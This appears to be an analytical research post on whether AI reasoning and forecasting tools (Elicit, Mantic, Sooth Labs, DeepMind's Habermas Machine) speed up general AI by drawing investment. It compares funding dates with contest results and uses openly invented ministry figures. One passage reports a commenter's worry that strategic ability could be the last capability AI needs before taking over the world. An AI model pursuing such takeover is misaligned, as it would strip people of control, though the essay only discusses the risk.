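Some of the events Altman cited are real, including Yudkowsky's part in getting DeepMind funded. DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Peter Thiel, its first major venture investor, through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. This is good evidence that people who worried about AI helped DeepMind find money. But they helped by providing an introduction rather than a warning, which does not show that fear of AI persuaded Thiel to invest.

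Commenters on the post also doubted that OpenAI had been essential to progress, or that warnings mattered much once companies could see large profits in AI. One objected that if nobody discussed the danger, people would still build AI, perhaps a little more slowly, but with less idea of what could go wrong. Even if Altman was right about the early years, a warning that helped start a laboratory in 2010 or 2015 could have influenced investment far more than the same warning would now, when companies already spend heavily on AI.

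## Arguments over whether AI reasoning tools could have this effect

People who build AI reasoning tools have a problem much like Yudkowsky's. Many of them fear AI and so want powerful people to understand it better, but a tool that reasons well also advertises what AI can do.

An AI reasoning tool is often a wrapper, meaning software that sends instructions and documents to another company's language model and organises the answers. A wrapper can have a demonstration effect if it reveals abilities that people had overlooked in a model already on sale, so it isn't necessarily harmless just because it doesn't improve the model. ChatGPT had such an effect even though it gave rivals little new technique. A minister who has watched a chatbot write limericks may see no reason to spend money on AI, but reconsider when a tool built on the same model predicts inflation better than the ministry's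 own economists.

Reasoning tools may also be unusually likely to reach people who can fund AI. Most AI products are for consumers or office workers, but tools for forecasting or policy analysis are for people who make large decisions, many of whom control budgets. The tools' advice could also encourage investment. If AI is about to become much more important, an accurate forecasting tool will predict that, and a minister who reads the forecast may decide that the country needs its own model.

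Good reasoning is useful for almost everything, including AI research. Readers raised this point in Ought's *AMA* (2022), an online question session with a non-profit laboratory of ten people. Ought had built Elicit, an AI research assistant that helped people review scientific papers, and aimed to automate open-ended reasoning. One reader called this "almost the most generic-problem-solving thing someone could aim for" and asked whether people could use it to plan military robots. Ought answered that every tool has some use outside its purpose, but that a tool made for the job would probably work better. This answer is fair for robots but weaker for AI research, because much of that research consists of reading papers and weighing evidence, which a research assistant is designed to help with.

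### Hype and diverted talent

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought gave the most direct reply to the worry in March 2025. They argue that some applications, such as automated negotiation tools, are peripheral to core AI progress and can change when powerful AI arrives in only two ways. They can hasten it by adding to general hype and so increasing investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other areas of AI. They conclude that the net effect is likely to be very small, and that a well-chosen application will matter mostly for other reasons.

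Hype would bring powerful AI closer and a loss of talent would delay it, but the net effect isn't necessarily small. A lot of hype and a tiny loss of talent would still bring powerful AI noticeably closer. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call the net effect "very small" but give no figures for either effect, so this is largely an assumption.

The point about talent also looks doubtful for reasoning tools. The main Forethought paper, which includes their argument as an appendix, suggests that perhaps 30 percent of people who work on existential risk should focus on AI applications now, and that more than half might do so later. If these people build the tools, much of the talent comes from AI safety rather than general AI. Moving them would do little to delay powerful AI and might leave less safety research done by the time it arrives, although some of the applications on the paper's list are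 safety research.

The point about hype is easier to defend, using the formula for the effect of ChatGPT's release. In its simplest form, extra investment equal to 1/365 of a year's total brings general AI forward by one day. Private investment in AI companies came to $145 billion in 2021, so a day cost about $400 million. At the rate Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are spending in 2026, a day costs about $2 billion. If the new money goes to general AI more directly than most investment does, as Habryka assumed, a day might cost a quarter of that.

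For comparison, Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy's) *Request for Proposals* offered $8 to $10 million in total for AI that helps with forecasting and sound reasoning. Even at the lower price, those projects would have to attract at least 50 times their funding from other investors to gain a day. Few tools will come near that, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt are probably right about a typical tool.

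The exceptions could still matter. ChatGPT was an application too, and even Christiano's low estimate of its effect was one to four weeks. Suppose that one reasoning tool in a thousand brings general AI forward by two weeks and the rest have no effect. The average effect is then about 20 minutes per tool, or about a day and a half for a hundred tools. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real one.

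Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also expect the market to catch up with charitable investment, perhaps within a year or two. If a company would have built the same tool six months later, a charity that builds it now brings both the hype and the tool's benefits forward by six months. Having a protective tool six months earlier could be very valuable, while six extra months of excitement about a forecasting tool will usually do little harm.

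Their reply covers only peripheral applications. They accept that automating research in one field could help automate it in another, and that such an application might have a real effect on timelines. One would then have to weigh the benefit of having it early against how much better prepared the world would be if powerful AI came later. Research assistants resemble this case more than they resemble automated negotiation.

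### If a tool helps everyone equally

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Ought's theory of change*, explained why Ought was building Elicit. When a reader asked whether Elicit might speed up capabilities research more than safety research, Stuhlmüller, one of Ought's founders, replied that the worry assumes Elicit is very useful, in which case it should also be "super useful" for other work, such as AI safety. He expected Elicit to reduce existential risk overall, by improving how people think about it and by moving machine learning towards systems easier to align with what people want. The more Elicit helped capabilities research, the larger he expected these benefits to be.

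Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so one objection is that an equally useful tool would do more for capabilities. But this imbalance matters less than it seems. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and a tool makes both kinds of research 10 percent faster. Dangerous AI then arrives about five and a half months early. Safety researchers have less time but work faster, so they finish exactly as much as they would have without the tool, regardless of how many more people work on capabilities.

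A tool that speeds up safety and capabilities research equally therefore leaves safety research no better or worse off. Work the tool can't speed up, which may include passing laws and negotiating treaties, loses five and a half months. If the tool makes safety research only 5 percent faster, safety researchers finish almost three months' less work, measured at their old pace, before dangerous AI arrives. If it makes their research 20 percent faster, they finish five and a half months' more. So Ought needed a tool that helped safety research more than capabilities research.

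AI may tend to help capabilities research more than conceptual safety research. A commenter on Forethought's *AI for epistemics* argued that AI is speeding up fields where feedback is quick and easy to get, such as mathematics and coding, while doing much less for philosophy or long-term strategy. Capabilities researchers get plenty of quick feedback, because they can test whether a change raises a model's score. Some safety researchers do too, but those who study conceptual questions mostly don't. Stuhlmüller said in 2022 that Ought would focus on safety researchers, especially conceptual ones, and admitted that it wasn't yet doing this very well.

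Stuhlmüller later set a higher standard in Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on a talk from October 2025. He asked how people's ability to understand and steer the world could grow faster than their ability to get things done. That is roughly what the calculation above requires, but he gave no evidence that Elicit achieves it. He said that most people use Elicit for questions in fields like biomedicine and pharmaceuticals, so it may not do much for either kind of AI research.

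The argument from equal usefulness is also about people who use a tool, whereas a demonstration effect works through people who see it. A minister can order a national AI programme after a half-hour presentation, even if the presentation makes no safety researcher more productive. Ought said it could monitor and restrict how people used Elicit, but it couldn't control what people concluded from seeing it work. Investors impressed by a demonstration will probably put most of their money into capabilities, because the market for capable models is much larger than the market for safety research.

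### Builders who want to impress

Some builders of AI reasoning tools want a demonstration effect. Lukas Finnveden of Forethought hoped that early tools would impress AI companies and governments. He distinguishes direct strategies, which try to make AI better at reasoning in ways that last, from indirect ones, which use demonstrations, tests and arguments to show that strong AI reasoning is coming, so that others invest and prepare. Finnveden considers the indirect strategy much easier, because a demonstration can "wake people up" even if the next model makes its method obsolete.

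Finnveden hoped that demonstrations of AI reasoning would encourage caution as well as investment. People who saw how well AI could reason might worry that AI companies would soon understand the world better than everyone else, and demand more transparency from them. But Finnveden was unsure whether a demonstration in one field would convince anyone. People may judge AI mainly by how clever a model seems, how well it scores on other tests or how fast AI is changing the world. If so, a forecasting tool won't create much hype about AI, but it also won't persuade anyone to invest in forecasting tools.

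Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting and decision tools, is more doubtful still. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025), Gooen argues that few people care about high-quality intellectual work, so the world would respond slowly even to AI that did it better than the best humans. Accurate forecasting remains a niche interest, and decision-makers often ignore it. Gooen guesses that a company with a 20 percent better overall strategy might grow its profits by only 0.5 percent. This is a good reason to expect a small V, but a tool can impress investors without being worth much to its users. Gooen also thinks the most popular intellectuals are better at marketing than at analysis, and a tool could attract money through marketing too.

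If a reasoning tool impresses people, they may become interested in other kinds of AI too. Finnveden thinks developers could improve AI at "understanding", such as forecasting and policy analysis, more than at "building", such as coding and AI research. Building usually offers better feedback and more precise mathematical models, while understanding relies more on messy evidence from many fields and on correcting for political bias. A method that helps with one may therefore help less with the other. But an investor may assume that a model that reasons well about a trade war will also reason well about chip design.

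Earlier cases suggest that interest in one AI application easily spreads to the wider field. Gmail's automatic sentence completion, a modest application, helped persuade Microsoft to invest in OpenAI. South Korea responded to a Go-playing program by setting up a fund for AI in general.

Builders also cannot choose what others learn from a demonstration. Ought wanted Elicit to be an "existence proof" of a safer way to build AI, which others would copy out of self-interest. Its method was to break a question into small steps that people could check. For example, a system determining whether a study was double-blind might first check whether there was a placebo, then find which paragraphs mentioned placebos, and then check whether a particular paragraph stated that there was one. The best-known reasoning models of the next few years were trained differently. DeepSeek and Moonshot, for instance,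 got good results without grading each step, so they did not copy Elicit's method.

Coefficient Giving says it seriously considered whether its grants might accelerate AI, for example by producing useful training data or encouraging developers to chase benchmark scores. It judged that the net effect was more likely to be positive, since the funding was modest and would go to specific uses rather than fundamental improvements in models. These are good reasons to expect the grants to produce few new techniques, but a cheap project can still draw a lot of investment and attention, as when the 1954 translation machine, which had a vocabulary of 250 words, helped attract millions of dollars.

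Coefficient Giving also hoped that public scores for truthfulness and similar qualities would start a "race to the top among AI developers". That would be a demonstration effect too, and it might extend beyond truthfulness, because the easiest way to raise a score may be to train a more capable model.

In April 2026, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* recommended building "appetite" for research on reasoning tools among frontier AI companies, large philanthropic funders and governments. It predicts that AI will do more and more of the development, so that anyone with enough computing power could build strong tools quickly. The two main risks it identifies are tools that subtly mislead people and tools that gain undeserved trust. It does not discuss whether the appetite could spread to general AI.

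A frontier lab's interest in reasoning tools could slow general AI if the tools took computing power from other research. In Greenblatt's model, a lab that moves 1 percent of its computing power from general research to reasoning tools slows its general software progress by about 0.45 percent, or more than a day and a half over a year. But if the tools make its researchers 1 percent more productive, that progress speeds up by about 0.55 percent, which more than offsets the loss.

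### A ministry in 2021 and in 2026

The threshold model helps to show when interest is likely to spread. All the numbers about the ministry in this example are invented.

A ministry is considering two programmes. The first would give its analysts AI reasoning tools. It would cost $30 million and be worth $100 million if it worked, so the ministry will fund it if the chance of success is above 0.3. The second would build a national language model and a data centre to train it. It would cost $400 million and be worth $1 billion if it worked, so its chance of success would have to be above 0.4.

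A start-up then shows the ministry a forecasting tool that has beaten the ministry's analysts on a hundred questions. This part of the example is imaginary too, since no such tool existed in 2021. The officials think a tool would have a 60 percent chance of doing this well if language models are good enough for the national model to succeed. Otherwise, they put the chance at 10 percent, since the start-up might have been lucky or chosen easy questions.

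In 2021, few of the officials have used a language model, and they give the national model a 0.2 chance of success. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, raises this to (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1), which is 0.6. In December 2026, when over a billion people use AI, the officials start at 0.95, and the same calculation raises their estimate to 0.99.

The officials' opinion of reasoning tools rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in both years. In 2026 they no longer doubt that AI can reason, but until they see their own analysts act on its forecasts, they may doubt that anyone in the ministry would.

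| | 2021 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the national model succeeds | rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | rises from 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Chance that the reasoning tools work | rises from 0.2 to 0.8 | rises from 0.2 to 0.8 |
| New spending on reasoning tools | $30 million | $30 million |
| New spending on general AI | $400 million | none, because the ministry had already decided to fund it |

In 2021, the demonstration brings more than $13 to general AI for every dollar it brings to reasoning tools, but in 2026 it brings money only to reasoning tools. Most people with money to invest now already know that general AI works, so someone who wants to promote reasoning tools without promoting general AI is in a better position than five years ago.

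Even the 2021 response would not have brought general AI forward by much. At that year's price, $400 million would bring it forward by about a day, and only if all the money went directly to general AI and nobody would have spent it otherwise. South Korea's fund after AlphaGo met neither condition.

The result for 2026 depends on which other programmes the ministry is considering. Suppose one would cost $970 million and be worth $1 billion. Its threshold is 0.97, so the ministry would start it if its belief rose from 0.95 to 0.99, and the demonstration would draw more than twice as much money to general AI as it did in 2021. Few programmes have a threshold between 0.95 and 0.99, but budgets are now so large that a small change in belief can occasionally move a lot of money.

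A tool can also raise V, even when nobody doubts that AI works. If a rival government had much better forecasts of markets or military movements, a ministry might decide it needed the most capable models available. *AI for AI for Epistemics* mentions the related risk that whoever has the best reasoning tools could use them to gain money or political power and stay ahead. Governments might then respond as the United States did to Sputnik.

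### Which tools carry more risk

The ministry's officials learned so much in 2021 because AI could do much more than they realized, and some audiences still underestimate it as much. Someone who uses a free chatbot to tidy emails might be surprised by a system that can work on a research question for a day. A tool is therefore riskier when its builders show it to such people.

How much people learn from a demonstration also depends on how surprising the result is. If the officials in 2021 had thought that even a poor language model had a 50 percent chance of passing the start-up's test, their estimate for the national model would have risen only from 0.2 to 0.23, and they would not have funded it. People would learn little about AI in general from a tool that looks up how often a public figure has been right, because it does a familiar job more conveniently. They would learn much more from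 a system whose strategic advice was clearly better than that of the best human experts.

Tools that help with AI research carry an additional risk, because AI companies can use them as well as learn from seeing them work. Automated safety research, one of the applications Forethought wants to speed up, is the hardest case, because designing experiments and interpreting results take similar skills whether the aim is a safer model or a more capable one. A company that sees an AI system do good safety research will probably conclude that it could do capabilities research too.

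In the discussion of Gooen's post, a commenter worried that strategic ability might be the last ability AI needs before it could take over the world, and suggested building more passive systems that check knowledge instead. Gooen replied that better strategy would give AI developers only limited help for some time. Gooen guessed that a company with a 10 percent better strategist might become 5 percent more effective in a year. But if a frontier lab's progress sped up by that much, it would gain 18 days a year, more than hype about most tools could plausibly add. For tools this close to AI research, the direct effect of using them may be a bigger concern than the demonstration effect.

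The audience also needs the means to act. Executives at frontier labs have the means, but they already know what their models can do. A reasoning tool is most likely to prompt new spending on general AI from people who control a lot of money and have an outdated view of AI, such as a finance minister or the head of a large company outside the technology industry.

Gooen suggests that builders could reduce the risk by giving the tools little publicity outside the community that builds them, accepting that they may be slow and expensive, designing them to be most useful to trusted people, and allowing them little freedom to act on their own. This would weaken the signal but make it harder to get many people to use the tools, which Stuhlmüller thinks may be the most important task. These measures are also hard to combine with Finnveden's hope of impressing governments and AI companies.

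A private trial could be a compromise, since a ministry's analysts can test a tool without investors watching. It could still draw investment, depending on who took part. Microsoft's private look at GPT-4 probably encouraged it to invest more in OpenAI.

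## What AI forecasting and research tools have drawn so far

Lukas Finnveden hoped that early reasoning tools would impress AI companies and governments, while Ozzie Gooen expected the world to respond slowly even to very good ones. A few tools have now been public long enough to check these expectations. The three best-documented companies, one that makes a research assistant and two that make forecasting systems, have raised or were raising about $110 million. Much of that money seems to have come before the results that might have attracted it.

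### Elicit

Ought raised $3.8 million in donations before it started work on Elicit, its research assistant. About 1,500 people a month used Elicit in 2021, according to Ought. In September 2023 Elicit became an independent company with $9 million from investors, led by the venture fund Fifty Years. By then it had more than 200,000 users a month. In February 2025 it raised another $22 million at a $100 million valuation and reported 400,000 monthly users. As of early November 2026, the company's website listed no further round.

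Elicit's user base grew more than a hundredfold before the first venture investment, so the money did follow a visible success. But ChatGPT came out before that investment, and in 2023 investors were moving money from other start-ups into many kinds of AI companies. Early versions of Elicit ran on GPT-3 (Tay, 2024, *Recap of AI powered search tool*). A venture capitalist who looked at Elicit in 2023 had probably already tried ChatGPT, and may therefore have been more willing to believe in a research assistant. If so, the success of general AI helped draw investment to the reasoning tool, while the tools' critics fear the opposite effect.

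Elicit made a similar connection when it announced the second round, arguing that AI could reshape the world economy as early as 2027 and that institutions lacked the tools to cope. Anyone who believes this has a reason to invest in Elicit, but also in the companies whose AI would reshape the economy.

Elicit's $31 million went mainly to its own application. In 2023 the company planned to spend the money on improving the product and hiring engineers and product managers. Some of it presumably reaches frontier labs as fees, since Elicit relies on other companies' models. Even if Elicit had passed on all of it, the total would equal about 22 minutes of combined spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at their 2026 rate.

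#### The frontier labs' research assistants

Google added Deep Research to its Gemini chatbot in December 2024. OpenAI released a tool of the same name in February 2025, and Anthropic released a similar one in April. All three search for sources and write a report with citations. People had been using Elicit to review scientific papers since 2021.

Nothing in the public record shows that Google or OpenAI built its research assistant because of Elicit, though people at both companies knew about it. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was an individual investor in Elicit's 2023 round, and Elicit named OpenAI among the places where its users worked.

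They would probably have built one anyway. In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited what it found, so it was working on the idea at about the same time as Ought. OpenAI's 2025 tool used a version of o3, the successor to o1, that the company had trained with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks. Models that could work through dozens of sources and stay on task had only just become available, which explains the timing better than a three-year-old example does.

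OpenAI's training method also differed from Ought's. If Elicit influenced OpenAI's tool at all, it was probably by showing that people wanted a research assistant, which OpenAI could also have learned from its own customers.

By early 2025, OpenAI may in turn have influenced Elicit. Elicit launched automated reports on February 26, just over three weeks after OpenAI released its tool, and a week later was advertising them as better than "other deep research tools". Elicit must have started work on the reports before OpenAI's release, but it was now competing with much larger companies for the same users' attention.

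#### Drug companies

Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an extract from an investor update, reports that the company's best market so far is health economics, in which drug companies estimate whether a medicine is worth its price. About six of the 20 largest drug companies have signed agreements with Elicit.

The update also gives a commercial reason why reasoning tools may attract less money than other AI products. Companies prefer to buy things whose payoff they can measure, and it is hard to measure whether a difficult decision was a good one. Elicit still hopes to be "in the relevant rooms" at government agencies and leading AI companies, and says it needs to start building those relationships early. This suggests that it doesn't yet have much influence there.

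### Forecasting

AI forecasting is a better test because its scores are public. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which developers enter programs (bots) and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. In the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the professionals answered 99 of them, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

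Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared the professionals with a team of the ten best bots over six seasons.

| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The score is logarithmic, so a lead of 20 points means, roughly, that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome 1.2 times as high a probability as the bots did. A lead of 0.26 points is practically a tie, and Wilson found that it was not statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than any single bot.

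An investor watching only these scores would have had little reason for excitement before mid-2026. The bots were further behind in spring 2025 than when the comparisons began.

Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won, the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. High places in the Cup can be misleading, because many people enter and answer only a few questions. In the summer 2025 Cup, a bot run by Metaculus came 37th of 551 entrants, but it was also 37th of the 51 who answered most of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Answering many questions can't explain first place, though, because the winner also had to beat everyone who answered as many as it did.

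#### Which came first, the money or the results

A system from Mantic, a London start-up, won. Mantic's chief executive, Toby Shevlane, is the researcher who counted the tweets about GPT-3. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article by an AI agent on a Russian-language site, reports that Mantic announced $25 million in investment on September 18 and attributes the investment to the win.

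The investors had probably agreed to invest before Mantic won. An undated job advertisement, Jack and Jill's *Member of Technical Staff at Mantic*, mentions a "fresh, unannounced major seed round" and says that Mantic had recently come fourth of more than 500 in the Cup. If Mantic had already won, the recruiter would surely have mentioned first place instead. Mantic may then have waited for a good moment to announce the deal. Fourth place could still have helped to persuade the investors.

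Mantic's first investment is even harder to credit to the contests. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reported the $4 million investment in August, just after the bots had lost to the professionals by 20 points. Investors were betting on a future result or on the team's good credentials.

The largest sum also came early. In April, Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) reported that Sooth Labs, founded by former Meta employees, was raising about $50 million at a valuation of about $335 million. The spring contest was still running, so the most recent of Wilson's comparisons was the 20-point defeat.

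At least one company started after both results. In November 2026, three co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set up Epochal to build AI that predicts the future, according to Vedomosti's *Сооснователи xAI Маска создали стартап для предсказания будущего с помощью ИИ* (2026). This may be an example of Forethought's argument about diverted talent, because people who could help build the most capable general models are working on forecasting instead. But they may have already been planning the company for months, or they may have been going to leave general AI research anyway.

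Some forecasting companies may not need investors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Preseen claimed to have multiplied its starting money 100,000 times on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. If forecasting tools can fund themselves this way, investment announcements will understate how much money good results bring in.

#### Who paid attention

Two of Mantic's investors have ties to large AI models: M12, Microsoft's venture fund, and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by a former chief technology officer of OpenAI. Their investments are the closest thing to a case of an AI developer acting because of a reasoning tool. But Thinking Machines also sells a service for adapting language models to particular tasks, and Mantic adapts models for forecasting, so Thinking Machines may have been investing in a potential customer. A stake in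 Mantic also doesn't mean that Microsoft or Thinking Machines changed its own research.

Jeff Dean and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, backed Sooth Labs, and Meta's chief technology officer advises it. Dean had already invested in Elicit. They all seem to have concluded that forecasting was a promising use for AI. A forecasting tool is unlikely to have made them more enthusiastic about AI as a whole, because they already knew what general models can do.

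People outside the AI industry have also used the tools. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published forecasts by three start-ups, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, beside those of experts. This is attention to the application itself, though giving it takes very little effort.

Professional forecasters disagree about how good the tools are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that the best systems were about level with the best human forecasters on its test. Good Judgment, which sells such people's forecasts, replied in *Not So Fast* that AI had not matched its forecasters in its work for clients, though it admitted that the sample was small. It also said that Metaculus's professionals had won every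 quarter "by a large margin". That fairly describes most of the contests up to mid-2025, but the professionals led by only 1.25 points in spring 2026.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, is one of those who changed their minds. In 2025 de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) judged that they were now close. Better forecasting results were part of the reason. De Neufville had also doubted that language models could produce original insights, but stopped doubting this when they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. As with Elicit and ChatGPT, progress in general AI made a reasoning tool more believable.

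That is probably the more common direction now. Mantic's system builds on other developers' general models, including GPT-6, so a good part of its success comes from those models. Someone impressed by Mantic could reasonably conclude that the underlying models deserve more investment too. But by September 2026, few large investors can have needed a forecasting contest to learn that the models were good.

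### Deliberation and fact-checking

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" helps groups find common ground. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, predicts how each member would rank them and puts forward the one with the broadest support. The model then revises that statement in response to the members' criticisms. DeepMind tested the system on more than 5,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in October 2024. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

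The paper got a lot of press coverage, but it is hard to find any large investment that resulted from it. OpenAI had already offered $1 million in grants for experiments in public input on AI in May 2023, seventeen months before the paper appeared. DeepMind had published an earlier version of the method in 2022, which could have influenced OpenAI, but OpenAI had reason to be interested without it, because its critics were already asking who had given a private company the right to decide how its models should behave.

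The clearest follow-on from the Habermas Machine is the later work of Michiel Bakker, one of its lead researchers, who helped study another tool for public reasoning, AI-written fact-checks for the social network X. Users of X propose short corrections, called Community Notes, which appear publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate them as helpful. In July 2025, X began letting AI programs write notes too, while people still decided which ones to show.

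Community Notes itself attracted imitators. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its American fact-checkers with a similar system, and TikTok began testing one in April. Both moves came before X let AI write notes, so they were responses to a system in which people wrote them. Meta also said it would start from X's published code, so it copied the technique as well as responding to evidence that it worked. Meta had political reasons too, since it announced the change two weeks before President Trump took office and Republicans had long accused its fact-checkers of bias. The change may also have saved money, because Meta no longer had to pay fact-checkers in the United States.

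### A small sum

The table compares each investment with the evidence that investors had at the time.

| Announcement | Amount (millions) | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit, September 2023 | $9 | 200,000 monthly users; ChatGPT ten months old |
| Elicit, February 2025 | $22 | 400,000 monthly users; OpenAI's research tool three weeks old |
| Mantic, August 2025 | $4 | Bots 20 points behind professionals |
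| Sooth Labs, April 2026 | about $50 | No newer comparison with professionals |
| Mantic, September 2026 | $25 | Victory in the Metaculus Cup, probably after investors had agreed |

The three investments from 2023 to 2025 total $35 million. Private investors put about 17,000 times as much, roughly $600 billion, into AI companies in those years. The two investments from 2026 total $75 million, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend in less than an hour. The table omits companies that did not announce what they raised, but even ten times the amount in the table would be a tiny share of total AI investment.

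These sums went to the applications, so they don't show how much the tools added to investment in general AI. If investors put another $100 million into general models because of Mantic's victory, that would be almost as much as everything in the table, but it would add only about 0.014 percent to what the four large companies plan to spend in 2026, which is too little to detect in the totals. The lack of a visible effect is therefore good evidence against a response as large as the one to ChatGPT, but very weak evidence against a small one.

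There are also few cases, and all of them are tools that became well known. There may be dozens of reasoning tools that attracted neither money nor attention, and including them would lower the average. There is no control group either. A researcher could create one by showing a forecasting tool to randomly chosen members of a group of officials, then asking the whole group how much they would spend on forecasting and on general AI. That would measure intentions rather than budgets, but it would be better evidence than the dates of funding announcements.

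Private influence on executives is harder to rule out. OpenAI's staff were using Elicit by 2023, and Google's chief scientist had invested in it, so someone may well have mentioned it when the two companies were planning their own research assistants. Kevin Scott's email about Google's language models stayed private for five years, and if an executive at a frontier lab has written a similar one about Elicit or Mantic, outsiders may never see it.
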